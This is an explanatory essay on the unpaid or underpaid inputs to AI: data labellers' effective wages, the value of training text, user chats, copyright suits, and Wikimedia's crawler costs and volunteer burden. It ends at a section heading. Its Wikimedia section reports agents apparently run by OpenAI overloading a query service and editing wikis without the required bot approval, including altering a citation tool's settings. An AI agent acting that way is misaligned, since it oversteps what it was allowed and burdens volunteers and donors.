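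Pay ranged from 30 cents for a thousand simple tasks to a few dollars for a single hard one, such as tracing every object in a picture, which can take an hour. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that some Venezuelans also solve captchas for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. At ten seconds per captcha, that would be 18 to 54 cents an hour. In Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026), Posada gives a similar rate of 50 cents an hour for the worst-paid data work.

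Scale AI, an American labelling company, tried paying by the hour instead. From March 2020 to April 2021 its platform Remotasks ran a programme in Venezuela with minimum hourly wages, bonuses and extra training. *How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, analyses the company's records of hours and payments. The programme attracted more and more people through 2020, and many made it their main job. But the rules for bonuses and penalties were unclear, and the company capped the hours it would pay for. MIT Technology Review puts the cap at 60 hours a week and reports that many workers found their hours undercounted. Scale said its records showed no outstanding payments.

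Mario, one of Posada's interviewees, was paid by the hour on a similar scheme. He had worked 17 hours and then another seven or eight overnight, but the platform did not count the overnight hours. Even if it paid him for the first 17, he got about 69% of the agreed hourly rate. He complained, and by evening the moderators had thrown him out of the group.

### What relatives and neighbours contribute

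None of the people Posada interviewed lived alone. María and Rogelio shared one account with their children, using two computers. The parents worked "full time", and three of the four children took over when their parents were tired or cooking lunch. Wilmar's mother-in-law looked after his children on weekdays, and cooked and cleaned. Eduardo's wife did the laundry, his mother made breakfast and dinner, and his aunt cleaned.

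Relatives also help workers get paid. Andrés had no passport, so his cousin set up the digital wallet that received his pay. In some places, neighbours help too. One interviewee got water from a well that a neighbour filled every morning with a shared pump.

Posada treats all this as social reproduction but concedes that much of it has no special link to data work. Eduardo's mother would presumably make breakfast whatever job her son had. Only the extra work that labelling causes should count as an input to it, such as the hours that Wilmar's mother-in-law adds so that he can stay at the screen, and nobody has measured that extra work separately.

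### The effective hourly wage

A piece rate pays for finished work that the client accepts. It leaves out:

- searching and waiting for tasks
- exams and training
- work that the client rejects or the platform never pays for
- fees for getting the money
- the computer, the internet connection and electricity.

Some of the costs of working from home are small. A laptop that draws 50 watts for 200 hours a month uses 10 kilowatt-hours, which cost a dollar or two in most countries. Transfer fees are higher. In *Deeply Embedded Wages*, Posada (2024) found that PayPal charged Venezuelans more than 5% on a $100 transfer, before any commission for changing dollars into bolívares.

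Non-payment may be worse still. Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 Latin American annotators for *From Double to Triple Burden*, and half said they received payment only sometimes or infrequently. The sample is small and limited to people willing to talk about their conditions, and Mushro works at Sapien AI, an annotation company.

The effective hourly wage takes all of this into account:

effective hourly wage = (pay − expenses) ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

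Workers in the Brazilian survey earned an average of $112 a month and worked about 15.5 hours a week, or 67 hours a month. If fees took 5% of their earnings, as in Venezuela, they kept $106. Their effective wage was then $1.58 an hour, provided the 67 hours include all the waiting and training.

The survey doesn't separate paid from unpaid time, though, and people asked about their working hours may forget the time they spend waiting for tasks. In a 2018 report for the International Labour Organization, Janine Berg and colleagues found that workers on five platforms spent about 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. If the Brazilians reported only their paid hours, they actually worked about 90 hours a month and their hourly wage falls to $1.19.

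Brazil's minimum wage lies between those two results. It was about $256 a month, or $1.34 an hour for a 44-hour week, going by Tubaro and colleagues' figures. So whether the average Brazilian data worker earned the legal minimum depends on how much unpaid time is counted. Earnings also varied a lot, and 28% of the Brazilians said they hadn't earned enough to spend on anything.

### The market for specialists

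By 2025 the leading laboratories were buying data work from specialists. A language model that already writes fluent legal prose learns little from someone sorting pictures, but it can still learn from a lawyer who corrects its reasoning. Firms such as Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI recruit these specialists and sell their work to the laboratories. Meanwhile, workers and researchers told Rest of World that simple tasks had become scarce and poorly paid for Venezuelans.

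The advertised pay is far higher. AITraining.jobs' job board, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, reported a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026. Only 18% of the jobs were open to people anywhere in the world. Rates for similar work vary widely. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

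These are offers, and they don't show how many hours of work a person gets. In October 2025 Mercor said that it had more than 30,000 experts, paid them over $85 an hour on average, and paid out more than $1.5 million a day. Dividing the daily total by the hourly rate gives about 17,600 hours, or 35 minutes a day for each expert. Many were probably inactive or between projects, but $85 an hour still seems a poor guide to what a typical expert earns in a month.

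The contract terms look similar to those in Venezuela. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, notes that gig-style terms have spread even to doctors and lawyers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that many remote workers in Europe and the US who train language models are not paid for training, meetings or breaks. It also describes a worker called John, who spent two unpaid hours preparing for a project that never happened.

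Former workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, claiming that the companies had wrongly classed employees as contractors. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. An annotation company will have trouble showing that annotation is outside its usual business. As employees, the workers would be entitled to the minimum wage for required training and for waiting time that the company controls. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale's compliance with wage law but dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

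Students, their parents and taxpayers paid to develop the expertise that the laboratories are buying. The hourly rate may still reflect that expense, since a doctor's fee normally includes a return on years of training, and $300 an hour probably does too. It is less clear that $24 an hour does. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees in a bad job market, and such people may accept a rate that includes no return on their education.

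In Venezuela, engineers with publicly funded degrees do repetitive tasks for foreign clients, and few of the tasks use what they learned. Tubaro and colleagues call this a "virtual brain drain". The country loses the engineering work they would otherwise have done, though that loss may have been small, at least at first, because the oil industry had collapsed.

### The Data Labelers Association and Fairwork

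Home workers find it hard to organise. Some of the Venezuelans in Posada's study used Facebook to propose a strike, after hearing that one had worked in the Philippines, but too many of them depended on the labelling platform to go through with it. *Uninvited protagonists*, a study of Venezuelan workers' personal networks, finds that these networks help workers cope more than they help them resist.

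Kenyan workers have got further in organising. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) profiles the Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day and then work a second job writing as the persona behind AI sex bots. The non-disclosure agreements matter for pay as well as health, because they stop workers from discussing a job and finding out that someone else gets twice as much for it.

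Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, pressures platforms from outside by scoring each one out of ten. It awards up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation, and gives a point only where it finds evidence. Graham, Alyanak and Valente (2025), in *Reflection AI*, argue that university teachers should use the scoring system to guide how they engage with AI tools. The scores make platforms easier to compare, but they can't be converted into money, and a platform may earn points for a policy that does little to raise wages.

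A good contract may not help much either. Tubaro and colleagues found that data workers in Madagascar were in a precarious position despite having employment contracts, because their employers are small firms with little money whose foreign clients can go elsewhere. They recommend laws that make the client at the top of the supply chain responsible for working conditions throughout it, as France's due diligence law does for large companies.

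### Whether this input is really unpriced

Platforms pay labellers for every accepted label, but not for the hours they spend waiting and training. Those unpaid hours are the most obvious reason to call the work unpriced. Where the waiting is predictable, an economist could fairly reply that the pay already accounts for it, since people soon learn how much waiting and training a platform involves and stay only if the pay makes up for it. Taxi fares similarly make up for the time drivers spend waiting at the rank. The argument is much weaker where a platform closes a worker's account and keeps the money.

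Much of the time home labellers spend waiting for work is wasted. In a hypothetical example, a batch contains ten hours of work, and 100 people each watch their screens for an hour hoping to get some of it. They spend 100 hours, but the client gets no more labels than if ten people had booked an hour each. Every additional watcher reduces the others' chances and adds nothing to the output. The platform has little reason to reduce this waste because it doesn't pay for the waiting. This is probably the best argument for calling home labelling an unpriced input.

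Buyer power is a buyer's ability to push pay down without losing its workers. Arindrajit Dube and colleagues measured it on Amazon's platform Mechanical Turk in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020). They found that a 10% cut in pay reduced the supply of labour by only about 1%, an elasticity of 0.1. In the standard model, a buyer facing an elasticity of *e* pays a fraction *e* ÷ (1 + *e*) of what the work is worth to it, here 9%. That is surely too low as a general estimate, since workers who accept one badly paid task may leave if every task pays badly. But Mechanical Turk's workers are mostly American, and buyers may have more power over Venezuelans, who have fewer alternatives. Most of what a buyer gains this way is a transfer from workers to clients.

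Household help takes up relatives' time, but the household also gets the wages. The simplest way to count this help is to divide pay by the relatives' extra hours as well as the worker's own. If a grandmother puts in one extra hour of childcare for every two hours of labelling, the family's effective hourly wage is a third lower than the worker's.

Defenders of the platforms say workers like the flexibility and earn more than they would locally. Many workers agree. Juan, whom Posada interviewed, had worked up to 14 hours a day on a farm in Colombia and was glad to set his own schedule at home. In Brazil, women often log in for short spells several times a day, which suits people with children. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a critical report on American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, also acknowledges that they value flexible work.

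People who label data at home can't always choose their hours. In a 2017 experiment with American job applicants, the economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais found that the average applicant would give up 8% of pay to work from home, and 20% to avoid a schedule that the employer sets at short notice. Home labelling offers the first benefit, but workers lose much of the second when tasks arrive at four in the morning. Venezuelans may value being at home more than those applicants did, because crime kept many Venezuelans indoors.

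Whether data work pays well by local standards depends on the comparison. Venezuela's minimum wage was under $20 a month in 2021, so the average of $70 a month from data work was several times as much. One worker in Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) said he could earn in a day what others earned in a month. But $70 is about half of the $138 average wage that Tubaro and colleagues cite, although that figure is slightly later and many of the people surveyed did not work full time. And $70 a month is far below the $50 a week that one of Posada's interviewees said his household needed for food alone.

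Even good work on a platform may not last. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who moved to Colombia, began labelling full-time for the platform Appen after she was diagnosed with acute diabetes. She earned around $70 a week, about as much as in a call centre, and could rest at home. By 2022 she earned $6 to $8 in some weeks, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal, although a rare good task could pay $300 in a few hours. At 35 she was still working on the platform, competing with thousands of others for tasks that paid 5 to 25 cents, according to *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*.

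## Text written by the public and used for training

Appen paid Oskarina Fuentes a few cents per task, but developers have paid nothing to most of the people whose web pages, forum posts and books they used to train language models. Prices for such text have come from researchers, licensing departments and a court settlement. Applied to a training set about the size of the one Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024, those prices give totals from about $1 billion to $9 trillion.

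### The cost of writing it all again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, used the replacement-cost method. For each of 64 large language models (LLMs) released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated the cost of paying people to write as many words as its training set contained. They assumed that the writers type 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. They chose both numbers to keep the estimate low. At those rates, a novel would take 39 hours to write and cost $150.

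For a training set of 15 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words in which models read text), the method works like this:

1. At 0.75 words per token, a common figure for English, 15 trillion tokens are 11.25 trillion words.
2. Thirty words a minute is 1,800 an hour, so the writing takes 6.25 billion hours. That is more than 3 million people typing full time for a year.
3. At $3.85 an hour, the wages come to about $24 billion.

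As a formula:

cost = tokens × words per token × hourly wage ÷ (60 × words per minute)

The cost doubles if the wage doubles or the speed halves. Kandpal and Raffel cite pay of $1 to $50 an hour for data annotation, which gives a sense of the possible range.

| Hourly wage | 30 words a minute | 10 words a minute | 5 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $6 billion | $19 billion | $38 billion |
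| $3.85 | $24 billion | $72 billion | $144 billion |
| $15 | $94 billion | $281 billion | $563 billion |
| $50 | $313 billion | $938 billion | $1.9 trillion |

The words-per-token assumption matters less. At 0.6 words per token, which may suit a dataset with many languages and a lot of code, the $24 billion estimate falls to $19 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel checked the method against the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Its 40 million words would cost $85,560 by their formula, but the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing, or about 80 cents a word. At that price the 15 trillion tokens would cost $9 trillion.

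Kandpal and Raffel take the gap as proof that their estimate is low. The estimate is clearly low for encyclopaedias, but much of the web is advertising copy and repetition that nobody would pay to replace. A developer who had to buy text would also buy less of it. Kandpal and Raffel cite research showing that a model can be trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality, so a quarter of the words, costing $6 billion, might be nearly enough.

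The paper's summary puts the cost of the datasets at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. In two of its examples, the ratio is 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which is well above that range. DeepSeek's ratio is so high mainly because its final training run was so cheap. The ratio falls when developers spend more on computing. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $24 billion on compute and infrastructure in about seven months. Training sets have grown too, but several models can share one, and adding up the cost for all 64 models would count many of the same pages repeatedly.

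### What licensees and Anthropic have paid

AI companies do pay some owners of text. In 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its forums, and News Corp's deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors $2,500 a title, half of a $5,000 fee, to let an AI company license their books for three years. Such contracts often cover more than training. For example, News Corp's also lets ChatGPT display its articles.

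Anthropic's settlement with authors provides another price. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites, and in July 2026 a federal judge approved a payment of $1.5 billion (AP, 2026). That is less than 9% of Anthropic's operating expenses for the following quarter. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books. The settlement pays the same amount for each book. A first instalment of $2,203.56, about 70% of the total, was due in the week of 23 November, so the full sum should be about $3,150. Trade publishers receive half by default, or about $21 million for Bloomsbury's 14,087 titles, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, found that some authors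 consider the payout small compared with the continuing threat from AI.

The settlement compensates only for piracy, so it is not really a price for training. It also excludes pirated books that were not registered with the US Copyright Office in time, because American law reserves statutory damages, which require no proof of loss, for registered works. The amount per book also depended on how many books were claimed. Eleven days before the deadline, claims covered about 54% of the books, and the Authors Guild notes that each claimed book would have earned around $4,876 if no more claims had come in.

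The prices are easier to compare per word. The table is based on assumed lengths of 70,000 words for a book and 30 words for a Reddit comment. Reddit had about 16 billion comments at the time of the deal.

| Source of the price | Per thousand words | Applied to 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's licence to Google | $0.13 a year | $1.4 billion a year |
| Kandpal and Raffel | $2.14 | $24 billion |
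| Anthropic settlement | $45 | $506 billion |
| HarperCollins licence | $71 for three years | $804 billion |
| *Britannica*'s real cost | $800 | $9 trillion |

Quality explains part of the spread, since *Britannica* paid for experts and editors while Reddit's comments include many jokes. Bargaining power explains much of the rest. Reddit had paid nothing for the comments, so almost any fee was a gain, and the people who wrote them had no say in the deal. HarperCollins asked each author, who could refuse. Anthropic was facing a trial that could have led to damages of up to $150,000 for each book it was found to have wilfully infringed.

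The figures in the last column are simple calculations and don't predict what a developer would pay. A developer facing a bill of $804 billion would instead use text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. Kandpal and Raffel list several collections of such text, each containing hundreds of billions to trillions of words.

### Paying by contribution to the model

A flat rate per word or book does not reflect how useful the text was. One alternative is to pay each contributor according to how much their text improved the model, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the rule to training data in *Data Shapley* (2019).

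Suppose a small medical AI assistant can be trained on text from three contributors: a textbook, a patients' forum that covers many of the same illnesses, and a cookbook. Its test score depends on which of them it was trained on.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Textbook | 40 |
| Forum | 30 |
| Cookbook | 20 |
| Textbook and forum | 50 |
| Textbook and cookbook | 60 |
| Forum and cookbook | 50 |
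| All three | 70 |

A simple way to value a text is to remove it from the training data and measure how far the model's score drops. The score falls by 20 without the textbook, 10 without the forum, and 20 without the cookbook. These drops add up to only 50 of the 70 points because the textbook and the forum partly overlap, and this method counts what they share for neither.

Shapley's rule adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the points each one adds on joining:

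| Order of joining | Textbook adds | Forum adds | Cookbook adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, forum, cookbook | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Textbook, cookbook, forum | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Forum, textbook, cookbook | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Forum, cookbook, textbook | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Cookbook, textbook, forum | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Cookbook, forum, textbook | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 30 | 20 | 20 |

The averages add up to 70. If the developer sets aside $700 for contributors, the textbook gets $300 and the other two get $200 each. The forum earns the same as the cookbook, although it scores higher on its own, because much of what it offers is also in the textbook.

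Three contributors require eight versions of the model, including one with no text. Twenty require about a million, and a frontier model has many millions of contributors. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample only some of the orders in which data can be added, and stop adding data once the score has almost stopped changing. Other researchers estimate a text's influence from a single trained model. Kandpal and Raffel judge that many of these methods are still impractical for large models. They also judge that the methods that need the least computation, which look for similar wording in the training text and the model's answer, are probably not accurate enough to set pay.

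Shapley's rule also only divides a sum that somebody else has chosen. If developers put $10 billion into a pool and shared it equally by the word, someone who had written 100,000 words on forums would get $89 from a training set of 15 trillion tokens. Another reason valuations of public text differ so much is that removing one person's posts would make no visible difference to the model, but removing everybody's would leave nothing to train on.

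### Whether reusing old text costs anything

The main objection to all these sums is that the text already existed and copying does not use it up. Its writers had other reasons to write it, such as a salary, readers, or enjoyment. Using it to train one more model costs society close to nothing, apart from the load crawlers put on websites. Replacement cost measures what the developer saved. That saving is not a harm to the writers, and the developer does not automatically owe it to them.

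Kandpal and Raffel describe this objection fairly. In their example, a software engineer reads a free blog post about the programming language Rust, makes the company's software much faster and gets promoted. Few people would say the engineer owes the blogger a share of the raise.

One reply is that a language model can compete with the people whose text it was trained on, whereas the engineer does not put the blogger out of business. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT came out, freelancers on the hiring site Upwork in the most exposed occupations, such as proofreading and copywriting, got 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month. The models were far weaker then than today's. But clients who paid less gained some of what the writers lost, so part of the loss is a transfer. The loss also has little to do with whose text a developer used, since a copywriter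 whose work appears in no training set loses the same clients.

A better reply is that AI can reduce how much people write in public in the future. R. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with similar forums in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to get. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other forums. Experienced users cut back as well as beginners, and the average quality of posts hardly changed, so the lost posts were not just the easy ones. This is a loss because the missing answers can't help other programmers or train future models. It is a reason to pay people for what they write from now on, but paying for posts from 2015 would do little to address it.

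Kandpal and Raffel's fairness argument is that people whose effort makes a product possible should share in what it earns, whether or not it harms them. The blogger's case looks different when a company copies nearly every blog and sells the result to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom then stop visiting blogs. Many writers put their work online expecting readers to visit, with whatever credit or advertising income that brought. This seems a good reason to give them some share of the profits, but it does not justify $24 billion or any other figure based on the cost of typing.

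Payment can also harm competition. Of ten developers that Kandpal and Raffel examined, eight would have owed more than 10% of a year's revenue at the $3.85 wage, including three that would have owed more than all of it. A bill that large would favour the richest companies, so the researchers suggest royalties, which a small developer would pay only as it earned.

### Data as labour

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three co-authors argue that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's activity that belongs to whoever collects it. They propose instead treating data as labour, which belongs to the people who produce it and earns them an income.

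The paper argues that people who get a free service in exchange for whatever data they happen to leave behind have no reason to supply better data, so everyone gets worse AI. It also argues that a few large platforms buy most of the data and can hold the price at zero. It therefore calls for something like trade unions for data, since a company can ignore one person who withholds their posts but not a hundred million who do so together.

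The market for specialists supports the first point. AI companies pay nothing for a doctor's old forum posts, but they will pay the same doctor by the hour to write new answers. The labour argument applies much better to this new work than to old text, because writers can no longer withhold text that developers copied years ago.

Lanier has suggested that a family of four might one day earn $20,000 a year from its data. Paying everyone in the United States at that rate would cost about $1.7 trillion a year, about 24 times Anthropic's recent annual rate of spending. The AI industry would have to be far larger than it is today to pay that much.

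### Conversations with assistants

Developers also collect new text from their users. Conversations show what people ask for, and developers learn which answers fail when users correct a mistake, ask for another try or click a thumbs-down. They can then train the next model to prefer the answers that worked.

In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford read the privacy policies of six American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic had previously not trained on ordinary consumer chats, but that autumn it asked users to choose whether to allow it, with the setting already on. It keeps chats for up to five years if users agree and for 30 days if they refuse. Business customers' chats are usually excluded from training by default, which suggests that customers with legal advice value their conversations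 more highly.

When Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month, the average answer was $98. That is the value of the assistant, and users who switch training off keep the same assistant at the same price. Users who leave training on are therefore paid nothing for their data, even if they pay for a subscription.

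In early 2025, OpenAI offered some software developers up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models in exchange for sharing their traffic with the company. At GPT-4o's list prices, a million tokens cost $2.50 to $10, or about a cent or less per thousand words.

A low price may be reasonable, because most users would have had the conversation anyway and sharing it takes no extra time. The main concern is privacy. Company staff or contractors may read some chats, and models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. People also tell assistants about their patients, colleagues and former partners, who had no say in whether the chats were shared. Opt-in collections avoid at least part of the problem. In WildChat, one of Kandpal and Raffel's examples, people agreed to share their chats with researchers before they began.

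### Courts and payment schemes in late 2026

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and judges have disagreed about how far this covers training. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in the Anthropic case that training on legally acquired books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated ones was not. The Authors Guild points out that the ruling on training applies only to the three authors who sued, because Alsup certified the class only for piracy. The same week, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had shown little harm to their market, but he added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that the US Copyright Office had concluded a month earlier that some training may qualify as fair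 use and some may not.

On 29 September 2026, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, an AI developer that had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. ROSS trained it on some 25,000 practice memos whose writers drew on Westlaw's summaries of legal points. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly and used the material for a very similar purpose. ROSS's system only returned passages from existing court opinions, so the decision does not settle the question of fair use for chatbots. Lawyers still expect to test its reasoning in the pending cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Some writers did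 not welcome the ruling, which Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls a disservice to fair use.

In the most closely watched case, Judge Sidney Stein in New York is handling the combined suits of the Authors Guild, the *New York Times* and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September, both sides asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. The companies say their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers say unlicensed copying produced competing products. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counts 56 outside briefs that Stein accepted on 6 November.

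In one of those briefs, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that markets for training licences now exist and that harm to them should count against fair use. Alsup and Chhabria had both rejected this kind of argument. It is partly circular, because an author loses a licence fee only if the law required a licence. The licence prices in the table above also depend on whether the law requires one. If Stein rules for OpenAI, publishers can charge only for what a developer can't easily copy, such as new articles or closed archives. If he rules against OpenAI, their prices will probably rise.

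In California, music publishers are suing Anthropic for training on song lyrics. On 21 October the judge seemed open to the company's fair-use defence, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But nine days later she called its arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new suits that month.

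Australia may replace some of this litigation with a payment scheme. Its government ruled out a general exception for AI training in October 2025, but Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) revealed that by September 2026 the government was considering ways to allow training on local content. In a letter of protest, the News/Media Alliance (2026) describes two reported options that would give developers legal protection, one if they paid into a fund and the other if they signed a set number of deals. Another option is extended collective licensing, which lets one body license the work of a whole group, usually including non-members who haven't opted out. On 2 November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) noted that the government had not yet published a draft law.

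Both groups object that such schemes would take away creators' control and pay them a fraction of what their work is worth. That is a serious worry for novelists and newspapers, which can negotiate for themselves. People who post on forums have no prospect of negotiating, and a fund could be the only way to pay them. The fund would first have to identify them, and Kandpal and Raffel point out that most web pages carry no machine-readable record of authorship.

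## Wikipedia and the cost of maintaining shared knowledge

An encyclopaedia, unlike a novel, needs updating after it is written. Wikipedia's volunteers have to record elections and deaths, correct mistakes and undo vandalism for as long as people rely on the site. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit funded mostly by donations, runs the servers for Wikipedia and its sister projects, such as the picture library Wikimedia Commons. AI developers copy these projects to train their models, which adds to the foundation's costs. The resulting AI products may also keep people from visiting Wikipedia and becoming editors.

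### Why crawlers cost more to serve than readers

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, explain why crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, are expensive for Wikimedia to serve. Wikimedia has data centres around the world, and each keeps copies of the pages that people nearby have recently opened. If the nearest centre has no copy of a page, the request goes to a core data centre, which has to look the page up and send it back. People tend to read the same popular pages, so the nearby copies meet most of their requests. Crawlers also download articles that nobody has opened for months, so a far larger share of their requests goes to the core.

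In April 2025 Wikimedia reported that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, the requests that reach its core data centres. If both figures count the same kind of request, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to reach those data centres.

Wikimedia also reported that its bandwidth use for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed the growth mainly to programs copying the 144 million images and other files on Commons. The 50% figure does not cover text.

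Wikimedia can normally absorb surges in traffic, but the constant load from bots leaves it less spare capacity. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 presidential debate that network traffic doubled. Some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly.

AI agents became a further problem in 2026. In May, the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search Wikimedia's database of facts, had a partial outage. Half of outside queries timed out, and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill, and Wikipedia's Donors Are Paying* (2026). On 5 October, the foundation said that agents it believed OpenAI had operated made hundreds of thousands of queries and "may have contributed" to the outage. OpenAI replied that it was working with Wikimedia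 to analyse the activity, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports.

### The size of the server bill

Wikimedia does not seem to have published a dollar figure for what crawlers cost it, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. In the year to June 2024 it spent about $3.1 million on internet hosting, out of total expenses of about $178 million. If bots caused 65% of the hosting bill, they cost it about $2 million that year. This estimate leaves out the cost of buying servers and paying engineers to block crawlers, so the true cost could be several times higher.

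It would still be small by the standards of the AI industry. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing its records for unintended agent activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). In a week, that comes to more than Wikimedia spends on hosting in a year.

Smaller hosts are less able to absorb such costs. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes open-source software projects that are struggling with the same kind of traffic and cannot practically sue.

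### The fall in human visits

People viewed about 8% fewer Wikipedia pages between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, Wikimedia arrived at this figure after an unusual surge in traffic in May, much of it apparently from Brazil, turned out to be bots imitating human readers. Wikimedia then improved its bot detection and reclassified the traffic from March to August. If similar bots were counted as people in 2024, part of the 8% is a correction rather than a loss of readers. Wikimedia blames social media as well as AI, so the whole fall can't be attributed to AI.

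*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how much Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above search results, reduced visits to Wikipedia. Google began showing them to American users in May 2024, but not by default in Germany or France until 2025. The paper compares visits from search engines to the English and German versions of about 500,000 articles before and after the American launch, then does the same with French. English visits fell by 5.5% relative to German and 4.8% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

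The effect on searches that showed an overview was probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed overviews for only some searches. But the size of the estimate depends on the comparison. Against Japanese articles, over a shorter period, the fall was 16.5%. The German and French results also become uncertain if traffic to the language editions diverged for other reasons by more than about 40% of the largest such divergence before the launch. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes how the study measures referrals.

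### What the volunteers do

Wikipedia's editors are unpaid, so there are no payroll records of their hours. In 2013 the researchers R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker estimated those hours from the timing of edits, treating edits made close together as one working session. By their estimate, which leaves out time spent reading sources away from the site, volunteers had worked about 100 million hours by 2012, an average of roughly nine million a year. At the $3.85 an hour that Kandpal and Raffel used for training text, replacing a year of this work would cost $35 million. At $30 an hour, it would cost $270 million.

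Machine-written text adds to editors' work. A model can produce a fluent article in seconds, with references that look real, and an editor must then open each reference to check whether it supports the sentence. In August 2025 Wikipedia adopted a policy letting editors nominate suspected AI-generated articles for "speedy deletion", which skips the usual week of discussion, according to *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. In March 2026 it banned using language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors still have to enforce the rule, and they may have to argue with the people who break it. After one AI agent was banned, its owner called the ban an "overreaction" and admitted that he might have suggested the agent write about it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*.

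OpenAI's agents also edited Wikimedia's sites, without seeking the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. Almost all their edits were tests in areas ordinary readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, probably to fetch data from other websites through it. Volunteers and security staff had to find and undo such edits.

There seems to be no published estimate of the hours that all this takes. A very rough one can start from a 2024 study by Creston Brooks and colleagues, in which detection software flagged about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles as AI-generated. English Wikipedia gains roughly 500 articles a day, so about 25 would be flagged. Checking them at an hour each would take about 9,000 hours a year, or 0.1% of nine million. But this estimate leaves out rejected drafts and changes to existing articles, and text from today's models is much harder to detect.

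### How fewer visits could mean fewer editors

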